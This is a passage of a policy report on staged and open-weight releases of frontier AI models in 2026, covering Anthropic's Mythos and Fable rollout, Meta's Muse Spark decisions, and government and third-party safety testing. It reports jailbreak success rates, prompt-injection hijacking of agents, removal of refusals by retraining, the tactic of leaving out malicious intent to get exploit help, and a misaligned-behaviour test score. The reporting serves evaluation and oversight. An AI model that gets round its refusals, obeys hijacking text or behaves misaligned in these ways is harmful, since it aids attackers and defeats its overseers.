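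| Date in 2026 | Who got access, or lost it |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, to Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | The public, to Fable 5; existing partners, to Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Everyone loses access to both after a US government order |
| Late June | More than 100 US organisations regain Mythos 5, then the public regains Fable 5 |
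| 21 August | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for three levels of access, which include Mythos 5.1 |

### What happened after the first stage

The partners found far more flaws than anyone could quickly fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that they had found more than ten thousand serious ones by 22 May. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

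Anthropic separately used Mythos Preview to scan more than a thousand open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Anthropic and six security firms checked 1,752 of these, with the firms doing most of the checking. About 91% were real, and 62% were both real and serious, so the model overrated the severity of many flaws but rarely reported one that didn't exist.

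Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. The figure was low partly because many reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some unannounced fixes. But some maintainers also asked the company to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Even after maintainers write a patch, users have to install it.

The stage gave defenders a head start, but seven weeks was too short for them to deal with what they had found. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic estimated that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer, including itself, yet had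 the safeguards needed for a general release.

One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) described safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. ITPro reported that when the system detects a risky request, it passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it released the model because it had become more confident in its safeguards, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026).

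Anthropic had been preparing for the abrupt change. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that before the launch, Anthropic's staff, outside companies and the US and British governments spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a broad range of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic had to publish the statement only three days after the launch, because the US government had ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from both new models. To comply, Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

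Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that the method they described was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the government first let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos again, and that general access to Fable returned on 30 June. Anthropic also agreed to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release.

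Whether or not the order was justified, Anthropic could obey it within hours only because it had never published the weights.

In August Anthropic widened access in a different way, by letting business customers have Mythos 5 scan their own code. Customers received only a list of flaws and suggested repairs, and couldn't type instructions to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a user has little chance to steer the model into writing an attack. The idea is sensible, but it works only while the company runs the model itself.

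Direct access remained limited in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Each company, rather than a neutral board, decides which defenders to trust. This gives it considerable power, because a security firm without access could lose customers to one that has it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI also vets those who want its less restricted models.

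### What a developer must show before the next stage

Anthropic named a condition for general release in advance, which OpenAI hadn't clearly done for GPT-2. In May it said it would need "far stronger safeguards". But neither that update nor the June announcement specified how strong they had to be, for example how many hours of attack they had to withstand or what kind of jailbreak would delay the launch. Outsiders learned from the release itself that Anthropic considered the condition met.

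The condition also concerned Anthropic's safeguards, not how many flaws had been fixed. The first stage was meant to give defenders time, but Anthropic did not require them to have fixed any particular share of the flaws. That is defensible for a hosted model that blocks most hacking requests, but it would be a poor rule for open weights, because attackers could remove the safeguards and use the model to attack software that was still unpatched. A developer planning to publish the weights of such a model would need evidence about how well the likely targets could defend themselves.

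Thinking Machines comes closer to asking for that evidence, because it wants each decision to depend partly on whether defenders are ready. But it hasn't settled how to measure readiness, what evidence justifies moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, or which changes should pause a release. It plans to publish access criteria and stop conditions later. *Beyond the Binary* also proposes tying wider access to demonstrated safety, and it finds no common standard for deciding when to open a model.

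None of these staged releases came with a precise, published stop condition. The closest was probably OpenAI's remark in 2019 that misuse would affect its timing. The US government stopped Fable 5, but Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

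A useful condition for release could be simple. A developer might promise to withhold a model's weights until maintainers had fixed 90% of the serious flaws the model had found in a named set of programs, and most users had installed the fixes. It could also promise to stop the release if a retrained version began finding new flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. An outside body could check both conditions without publishing details that would help attackers.

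However, competitors may not wait. If Anthropic's estimate of 6 to 12 months was right, a developer whose conditions took two years to meet would still be withholding its model long after others had released similar ones. It would then have to decide whether its original conditions still made sense. Stating in advance what a competitor's release would change could make that decision more credible.

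## Why Meta withheld Muse Spark in April 2026 and opened a later version in October

Before 2026 Meta was the best-known American publisher of open-weight language models, thanks to its Llama series. In April 2026 it withheld the weights of Muse Spark, which The Decoder described as Meta's first frontier model and its first without open weights. Six months later Meta published the weights of a newer version, which was probably more capable than the one it had withheld.

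### From Llama to a closed model

Mark Zuckerberg had hinted at the change in a policy paper on 30 July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Live Science reported this as a decision to stop releasing the company's most powerful systems to the public. Zuckerberg's wording was less definite, and he didn't name a risk or test result that would lead Meta to keep a model's weights private.

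Meta was also rebuilding its AI division after the disappointment of Llama 4. In June 2025, according to *Life After Llama*, it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer, and began offering recruits pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Wang's team spent nine months overhauling how Meta designs and trains models. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Having just paid for this advantage, Meta had an obvious reason not to give rivals the resulting model.

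Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 as a closed model to run its Meta AI assistant. The same day, Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

### What Meta found in April

On launch day Meta also announced a revised safety framework, which *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) calls "more rigorous". Meta's safety report on Muse Spark, dated 28 April, rated the model in the framework's three areas of risk.

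| Risk | Rating before safeguards | Rating for release in Meta AI | Meta's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High | Moderate or lower | Refusals and monitoring reduce the risk |
| Hacking | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | The model is too weak at realistic attacks |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | The model lacks the necessary mix of abilities and tendencies |

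Meta gave Muse Spark the high rating as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model, released without safeguards, would materially help someone carry out an attack. It did not find that the model would enable one.

Muse Spark beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on seven of the ten chemical and biological tests in Meta's scorecard. It scored 87.3% on the laboratory test ProtocolQA, compared with 77.5% for GPT-5.4. It was clearly worse at using biological design software, scoring 46.2 to GPT-5.4's 58.5. Meta's bottleneck tests were more informative, because many of the scorecard tests measure skills that legitimate scientists also need. Muse Spark passed 30 of the 44 bottleneck tasks.

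Muse Spark scored within a point of all three closed models in the comparison on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, which test knowledge of hacking, but well below them on practical hacking tests.

| Test | Muse Spark | Best rival result Meta cites |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 65.4% | 93.0% (Claude Opus 4.6, on 37 of the 40 puzzles) |
| CyberGym, flaws in real software | 43.5% | 66.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
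| Irregular's simulated break-ins | 0% | 11.0% (GPT-5.4, on an earlier version) |

Meta based the hacking rating mainly on Muse Spark's lack of skill, though it also mentioned the model's refusals and Meta's monitoring for misuse. People who download a model's weights can remove its refusals but can't easily make it better at hacking, so the rating would probably have held for published weights too, unless retraining made the model much more skilled.

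The margin was smaller for the loss-of-control rating. Muse Spark scored 47.7% on a test of misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better and the framework's illustrative limit is 50%. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

### Why Meta's safeguards count for less in a download

Meta's April verdict applied only to Muse Spark's use in Meta AI. Meta relied on three kinds of safeguard to lower the chemical and biological risk from high: the assistant refuses dangerous requests, Meta detects and deters people who keep trying, and Meta monitors behaviour over long periods for signs of a potential attacker. The last two depend on Meta seeing what people type, so neither would work if someone ran the model on their own computer.

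A downloaded copy of the model would still refuse harmful requests, at least until someone removed the refusals. But Meta's best refusal scores come from tests of the deployed assistant, which has protections beyond the model's own training. In those tests, the assistant refused 98.0% of requests on BioTIER and 99.4% of requests about chemical agents.

Meta did attack the model on its own in other tests. When an attacking AI adapted its approach over several turns of conversation, it got Muse Spark to break Meta's general content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Opus 4.6. Attacks seeking help with hacking succeeded only 9.0% of the time. Putting the model inside Meta AI reduced this to 8.2%, so nearly all of the protection came from the model's training. That protection would remain if Meta published the model without its filters, but an attacker with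 the weights could try to remove it by retraining the model.

Under Meta's April 2026 framework, Muse Spark's high rating for chemical and biological risk meant that it could qualify for open release only if its safeguards withstood retraining. No developer had publicly shown that refusal training could withstand it.

The February 2025 version of the framework would probably have allowed Meta to release Muse Spark's weights. Its standard for a high rating was that a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, and Meta could hardly have said that of Muse Spark when the unnamed open-weight Model A did almost as well on the bottleneck tests. Meta would probably have rated Muse Spark moderate or lower, and the old framework's instruction for such models was "Release". The April revision softened the consequences of a high rating, but it probably made the rules stricter for Muse Spark's weights.

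The framework therefore gave Meta a sufficient reason to keep the weights private, though it may not have been the actual reason. The summary of Meta's report covers why the company thought Muse Spark was safe enough for Meta AI, but not whether it considered publishing the weights and decided against it.

### From a closed product to open weights

Meta updated Muse Spark several times over the next six months and gradually widened access to the family.

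| Date in 2026 | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| 8 April | Launched Muse Spark in Meta AI |
| June | Added Muse Spark Contemplating to Meta AI |
| July | Released Muse Spark 1.1 and offered it through an API |
| August | Promised new open models and published the weights of the small Muse Glimmer |
| 2 September | Released Muse Spark 1.3 as a closed model |
| Mid-October | Launched the stronger Muse Wonder as a closed model |
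| 15 October | Published the weights of Muse Spark Open |

In its June report on Contemplating, Meta (2026) concluded that the existing safeguards were still adequate. It again relied on safeguards when it released version 1.1 in July, and it kept control of the weights in both cases.

On 10 August Zuckerberg announced that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". That month Meta released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights. Its model card, reproduced in *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. According to Lambert, Wang said at the time of the release that Meta was also preparing to open Muse Spark 1.2.

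Under the April framework, the chief AI officer approves releases, so Wang, who announced the plan, would also judge whether the model was safe enough. Meta may already have finished most of the testing by August. If it hadn't, his announcement would have made it more awkward to act on an unfavourable result.

Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Meta would not say whether it would release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.3. In *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), Meta explained that it was holding back the model's most intensive reasoning mode until it had finished more safety tests.

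When Meta launched Muse Wonder in October, Wang cited security and performance as reasons for keeping a model closed, Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Security is a reason to worry about who gets the weights, but performance could mean several things, including that Meta's best model is too valuable to give away. Wang was talking about a stronger model than Muse Spark, so his answer is only indirect evidence about the April decision.

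### What Meta published with Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 under a new name (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Meta advertises that it runs on two Apple Mac Studio computers, which together have about a terabyte of memory. A private user can therefore run it at home, without renting servers from a company that might notice misuse.

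Retraining a model this large takes much more hardware, but Meta made the software side easy. PyTorch, which maintains widely used tools for building AI models, announced support on release day for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open on examples and for training it by reward. OpenAI had used these two methods on gpt-oss to simulate an attacker. Customers need these methods to adapt the model to their work, but criminals can use them too.

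Meta's announcement devotes three short paragraphs to safety. Meta said it gave the model extra safety training because it was publishing the weights, and reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It also evaluated the model under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and reported that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

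The announcement doesn't give the model's risk ratings or mention tests on a retrained version. According to the model card, as quoted by Lambert, the extra training makes the model harder to misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". The card also recommends that companies add their own guardrails when they build products with the model. The training was therefore meant to make up for the missing filters. It helps against someone who types dangerous requests into an unmodified copy, but preventing misuse by someone who retrains the model is a different and much harder problem.

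Lambert estimates that the extra training lowered the model's score on a general index of AI ability by about one point, which suggests that it left Muse Spark's general abilities almost intact. Some observers had suspected a much larger loss because they compared Muse Spark Open with the wrong version, 1.3, which came out earlier and scored higher. The small loss doesn't show how easily someone could undo the training.

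In its April framework, Meta had promised to publish a report with each major release and to update the report promptly if a closed model became open. The reports were supposed to explain the decision for each area of risk and describe how hard the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities. Meta dated its first Muse Spark report 20 days after that model's launch, so a short wait would not have been unusual. But in April, an outsider who found a serious mistake in the report could still have persuaded Meta to change or withdraw the product, whereas people had been downloading the weights of Muse Spark Open since the first day.

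### Did Meta find the later model less dangerous?

A drop in capability is the least likely explanation for Meta's decision to open the later version. Version 1.1 made a "jump in intelligence", according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, and Meta rated it as high risk before safeguards in at least one of the two misuse areas. Version 1.2, the opened model, would be less dangerous than the withheld one only if it had lost dangerous skills while Meta was improving its other skills. That is possible if Meta removed dangerous material from the training data, but its announcement mentions only additional safety training.

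Meta says it opened version 1.2 because the model met the company's thresholds. If the April rules still applied, there are two ways this could have happened. Meta might have rated the model moderate or lower even before safeguards. The April rating was cautious enough that a later one could be lower, and better tests may have shown that high scores on biology questions didn't translate into real help for an attacker. Or Meta might have rated the model high and then found that its safeguards still worked after retraining.

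The second would be remarkable, since Casper and colleagues had found in March that outside attackers could quickly undo even the best safety training. Meta would have good reason to advertise a solution to this problem, but it claimed only "strong safeguards" in its announcement.

The record supports Meta's claim that it did extra safety work, but not the stronger claim that this work made the weights safe to publish. To support the stronger claim, Meta would need to publish the model's rating before safeguards and the scores of a version trained for misuse. Meta's April framework called for such training before any open release, so Meta has those scores if it kept that rule.

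### Stronger models that were already available

People could already download better models when Meta published Muse Spark Open. Lambert places it above Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and close to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but behind Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released on 18 August. A criminal looking for the most capable free model in October would probably not have chosen Meta's.

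This is a good argument that the release added little risk, particularly in hacking, where DeepSeek V4.1-Flash did well in Moonshot's later tests. The argument is weaker for biology, because a general index doesn't measure a model's knowledge of pathogens or its ability to correct a novice's mistakes. It also rests on the unargued assumption that the Chinese releases were acceptable, or at least that Meta could do nothing about them.

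But the argument does not easily explain why Meta changed its mind, because Meta already knew in April that Model A was almost as good as Muse Spark on the bottleneck tests. If Meta had cared only about how much a release would add to the risk, the April evidence about chemical and biological weapons would already have favoured publication, as would Muse Spark's poor hacking scores.

Something else must have changed, or Meta must have given rivals' models more weight in October than in April. Under the April framework, Meta assessed whether a harm was possible without any general-purpose AI, so a rival's release could not by itself make a dangerous model acceptable. In its October announcement, Meta doesn't mention Chinese models or claim that Muse Spark Open adds little to existing risks. OpenAI and Thinking Machines had both made that claim about their open models.

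### New rules and a different view of the risk

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 became the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026 and the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework by October. The April version came with a change log listing the new definition of high risk, the addition of loss of control and the new reporting duties. The October announcement gives only the new name, so readers can't tell from it whether "met the thresholds" refers to the same thresholds as in April.

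Under Meta's April framework, two executives rated and approved models. In August, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model met them. He argued that no one, including him, should make such decisions alone. This is an improvement on paper, although Zuckerberg acknowledges that he controls the company as its founder. Meta's October announcement doesn't mention the board, so it doesn't show whether the directors reviewed Muse Spark Open.

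Zuckerberg's August essay also takes a more relaxed view of biological and chemical risk than the April framework. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wants AI companies to keep reducing the risk but expects controls on physical materials to work better than controls on knowledge. He writes that Meta and others should adjust their strategy if harmful cases begin to appear.

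The historical point is somewhat persuasive, since nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack even with expert help. But Meta can't recall Muse Spark Open after an incident, so waiting for harmful cases is a strategy for closed models. The April framework suits open weights much better because it was designed to find the danger before release.

Zuckerberg argues that wide access makes everyone safer from hacking, because defenders can use the same models as attackers to find and repair flaws. He also proposes giving the government early versions of new models during training, so that its engineers can protect critical systems first. Someone who believes this will see less reason to withhold a model that is good at hacking.

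An executive with these views might read an uncertain test result more generously. Zuckerberg published them two months before the release, so the timing fits. But he had also defended open models in earlier years, and the essay doesn't say that Meta relaxed any threshold. A change in the rules is still a plausible explanation, and someone could confirm or reject it by comparing the April and October frameworks line by line.

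### Business and political reasons

Both decisions fit Meta's commercial interests well. In April, Muse Spark was the first product of a very expensive reorganisation, and Meta had nothing better to sell. By 15 October it had Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, so it would lose few customers by giving away version 1.2.

Meta can also afford to give models away more easily than some rivals. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta's advertising revenue can pay for its models, while other labs depend on subscriptions and API sales. When Meta started charging for version 1.1, it undercut most competitors, and Zuckerberg complained about their "very high margins". A good free model puts further pressure on those margins.

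The licence protects some of Meta's income. Companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue need a separate agreement to build products on the model, and products that use it must display "Built with Muse". Lambert expects many users to ignore the conditions and Meta to pursue only the worst offenders.

Meta may also have chosen the date with competitors in mind. Reflection and Mistral had announced new open models but not yet published the weights, and Meta released a stronger model before either of them did. Lambert has found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and ability. The best American open model could therefore become very popular even if several Chinese ones were better.

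Zuckerberg is open about the political motive. He wants the United States and its allies to lead in open-source AI, and he warns that delaying American models by even a month could help foreign competitors. He uses the same argument to ask for looser rules on training data and on learning from other companies' models. Meta's announcement title called Muse Spark Open "the most capable US open-weight model to date", and a strong American model makes his case easier to present in Washington. European law gave Meta less of an incentive because, as Constantin explains, the EU's exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models.

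These motives explain why Meta wanted to publish a strong open model in the autumn of 2026, and the evidence for them is better than the evidence for any change in the model's safety. They don't show that Meta ignored a bad test result. A company that cared only about profit would keep its best model and give away an older one, but so would a company that was cautious about safety and waited until stronger open models were available. Meta's treatment of Muse Wonder fits both descriptions, as does Wang's explanation, which cited security and performance.

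## What developers publish about their tests, and how far it can be trusted

Meta promised a full safety report on Muse Spark Open but published the weights first. Other developers have promised less. The table compares what developers published about the safety of seven open-weight models. "None" means the developer published nothing of that kind, though it may have run the test.

| Model | Dangerous-capability results | Stated thresholds | Fine-tuning test | Outside testers |
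|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | Refusal scores only, eight months later | None | None | None named |
| Gemma 3 (March 2025) | A verdict of low weapons knowledge, without scores | None | None | None named |
| Qwen3 (April 2025) | None | None | None | None named |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Scores in biology and hacking | "High" in OpenAI's framework | Yes, with scores | SecureBio, with METR and others reviewing the method |
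| Inkling (July 2026) | A verdict, without scores | None | Refusals removed, without scores | Four organisations |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking scores, nothing on biology | None | None | None named |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | A verdict, with a full report promised | Met, according to Meta | Not mentioned in the announcement | Irregular and Apollo, on the closed April version |

Only OpenAI published scores, a threshold and a fine-tuning test together. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes multiple-choice tests of the model's knowledge of weapons and concludes that it knows little, but readers can't tell what level of knowledge Google would consider too high. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers general ability at length but has no section on dangerous capabilities.

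Reflection and Mistral published scores for Beam and Mistral Large 4 before they published the weights, as Lambert noted in October. Until the weights were out, nobody outside the two companies could rerun the tests on their own machines.

### Tests that developers ran but did not report

A lack of published results is weak evidence that a developer ran no tests, as DeepSeek's R1 shows. DeepSeek published the model's weights in January 2025 with no safety results. In September, after people had been downloading the weights for eight months, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described R1 in *Nature* and added a comparison on public sets of harmful requests. The comparison covered only refusals and rated R1's safety as moderate and similar to that of GPT-4o. DeepSeek may have run those tests before the release or long after it.

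Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, tested GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights but reported little of what it learned. It launched the model on its own service on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners took part. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, doesn't name the partners or mention their findings, so readers can't tell whether they found anything serious or what would have made Zhipu wait longer.

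Zhipu did describe its safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that the company screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and has trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Critics say these are harder to enforce once anyone can download the model.

### Hacking scores as a selling point

Zhipu's model card for GLM-5.3 presents the model's hacking ability as an achievement. It says the skill "developed faster than we expected" and that the model leads on CyberGym with a score of 84.5. The card also lists the time limits, software and settings for each test.

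A company that advertises a hacking score has an incentive to make it as high as it can. This makes the score more useful to a reader worried about misuse than one from a half-hearted test by a company hoping for a low score. But the card gives no threshold, so readers can't tell whether these scores came close to stopping the release, or whether any score could have.

The card also contains what is effectively a fine-tuning result for the previous model, GLM-5.2, because Zhipu built both models on the same base and attributes every improvement to later training.

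| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |

Further training could make GLM-5.2, which Zhipu published in June, more than twice as good at exploiting flaws. Few attackers have Zhipu's data, skill and computing power, so this is close to an upper limit on what most of them could achieve in two months. Still, it would have been a serious mistake to assume that extra training would barely improve GLM-5.2 at hacking, as OpenAI had found with gpt-oss.

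### How CAISI tests downloaded weights

Publishing weights lets outsiders test a model without asking its developer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has tested several Chinese models this way. Its fullest recent account is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release. Zhipu, the model's developer, had published no results for it on hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take over an AI agent.

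CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on servers it rented, using the settings Zhipu recommends. It first reproduced two of Zhipu's published scores to make sure it had set up the model correctly, then ran its own selection of tests. In one of these, ExploitBench, a model receives a vulnerable version of the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws, and the model earns credit for each of 16 milestones, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code.

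| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench, building attacks | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
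| CTF-Archive, difficult hacking puzzles | Yes | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote. Memorised answers may partly explain why GLM-5.2 compares less well on PortBench than on public tests. The difficulty of the tests also matters, since the closed models lead clearly on ExploitBench too, which anyone can download.

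### Two months behind or eight

CAISI found a larger discrepancy when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with closed models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

To combine results from many tests, CAISI uses a method from school examinations. It gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the table of successes and failures. The model's chance of solving the task is

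p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek could get its more flattering result by choosing which tests to report, without falsifying any scores. CAISI reproduced its score on GPQA Diamond, where V4 was only a point behind Opus 4.6. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive, 16 on PortBench and 17 on a partly private set of abstract puzzles, all of which DeepSeek had left out of its report. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

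A developer that wanted to reassure the public could do the reverse and report only the dangerous-capability tests on which its model scored low. Committing to a list of tests in advance would guard against both kinds of selective reporting.

CAISI has interests of its own. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, the US commerce secretary used the results to declare that American AI dominates. CAISI has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists ensuring American dominance of international standards among the center's duties. However, CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models, such as its finding that publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2. Other researchers can download the same weights and repeat the public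 tests, but they can't check CAISI's PortBench results.

### Safeguards that worked only against obvious requests

In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around refusals. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely to follow hijackers' instructions as agents built on the leading American models.

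GLM-5.2 did much better on a similar test the following year. CAISI gave it 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, then repeated them using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most requests both times, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without mentioning any crime, and it refused none of them. A developer could truthfully publish only the first result and leave readers thinking that its model won't help hackers, even though an attacker could get its help by leaving out the motive.

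CAISI's biology results are harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. It also left the model's trained refusals in place. This hardly affected the hacking tests, where the model complied anyway, but the biology results don't show what GLM-5.2 could tell someone who had removed its refusals. Zhipu has published nothing that answers the question OpenAI asked about gpt-oss, and CAISI's test doesn't answer it for GLM-5.2 either.

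### Outside results usually come too late

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI published test results on the model's hacking abilities on 23 July, before the weights came out, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same assessment. It never reached the final milestone, running arbitrary code, which the most capable closed models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers also tried it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got to step 17 on average, six steps further than GLM-5.2, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

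Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That might have been enough for a high rating under Meta's April framework, but the framework counts only attacks that set off no alarm, and the test network had no alarms or defenders. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies if someone gave it a way into their networks.

The two institutes tested the model early, but because of how Moonshot hosted it, they could run only a few of their tests and estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. UK AISI planned to test it more fully once it could download the weights. The security company Irregular later ran its own copy, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short technical tasks, including forging certificates and breaking into several computers in sequence. Testing a hosted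 model lets outsiders warn a developer while it can still reconsider the release, but they may need the weights to test thoroughly. A developer could resolve this by giving a few testers the weights early, at some risk of a leak.

The main outside results on GLM-5.3 all came after Zhipu had published the weights. CAISI's assessment followed about three weeks later, on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic researchers on 29 September, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing closed model and benefits when releasing open models looks reckless, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and try the same techniques on it.

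In late October, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October and found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

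The Japanese result supports what Zhipu had said about its own model in August. Zhipu's scores therefore seem to have been honest, and a reader who took them seriously would have known about the danger before the weights were released. The company did not explain why it considered that danger acceptable. Baptista and Chen report only its general argument that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools for defence without depending on a few closed companies.

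One possible justification is that closed models were already much better. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. But the strongest of those models had filters or restricted access, so the comparison is weak evidence of what an attacker could already use.

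### Grading the disclosures

Several groups have tried to judge developers' reports systematically. The most relevant standard for biology is *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which covers chemical and biological tests. Its designers consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and non-profit groups. Under *STREAM*, developers should explain which threat a test concerns, how they wrote and marked it, and how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities. They should also report how the model performed, how people or other models performed on the same test, and how the developers interpreted the results.

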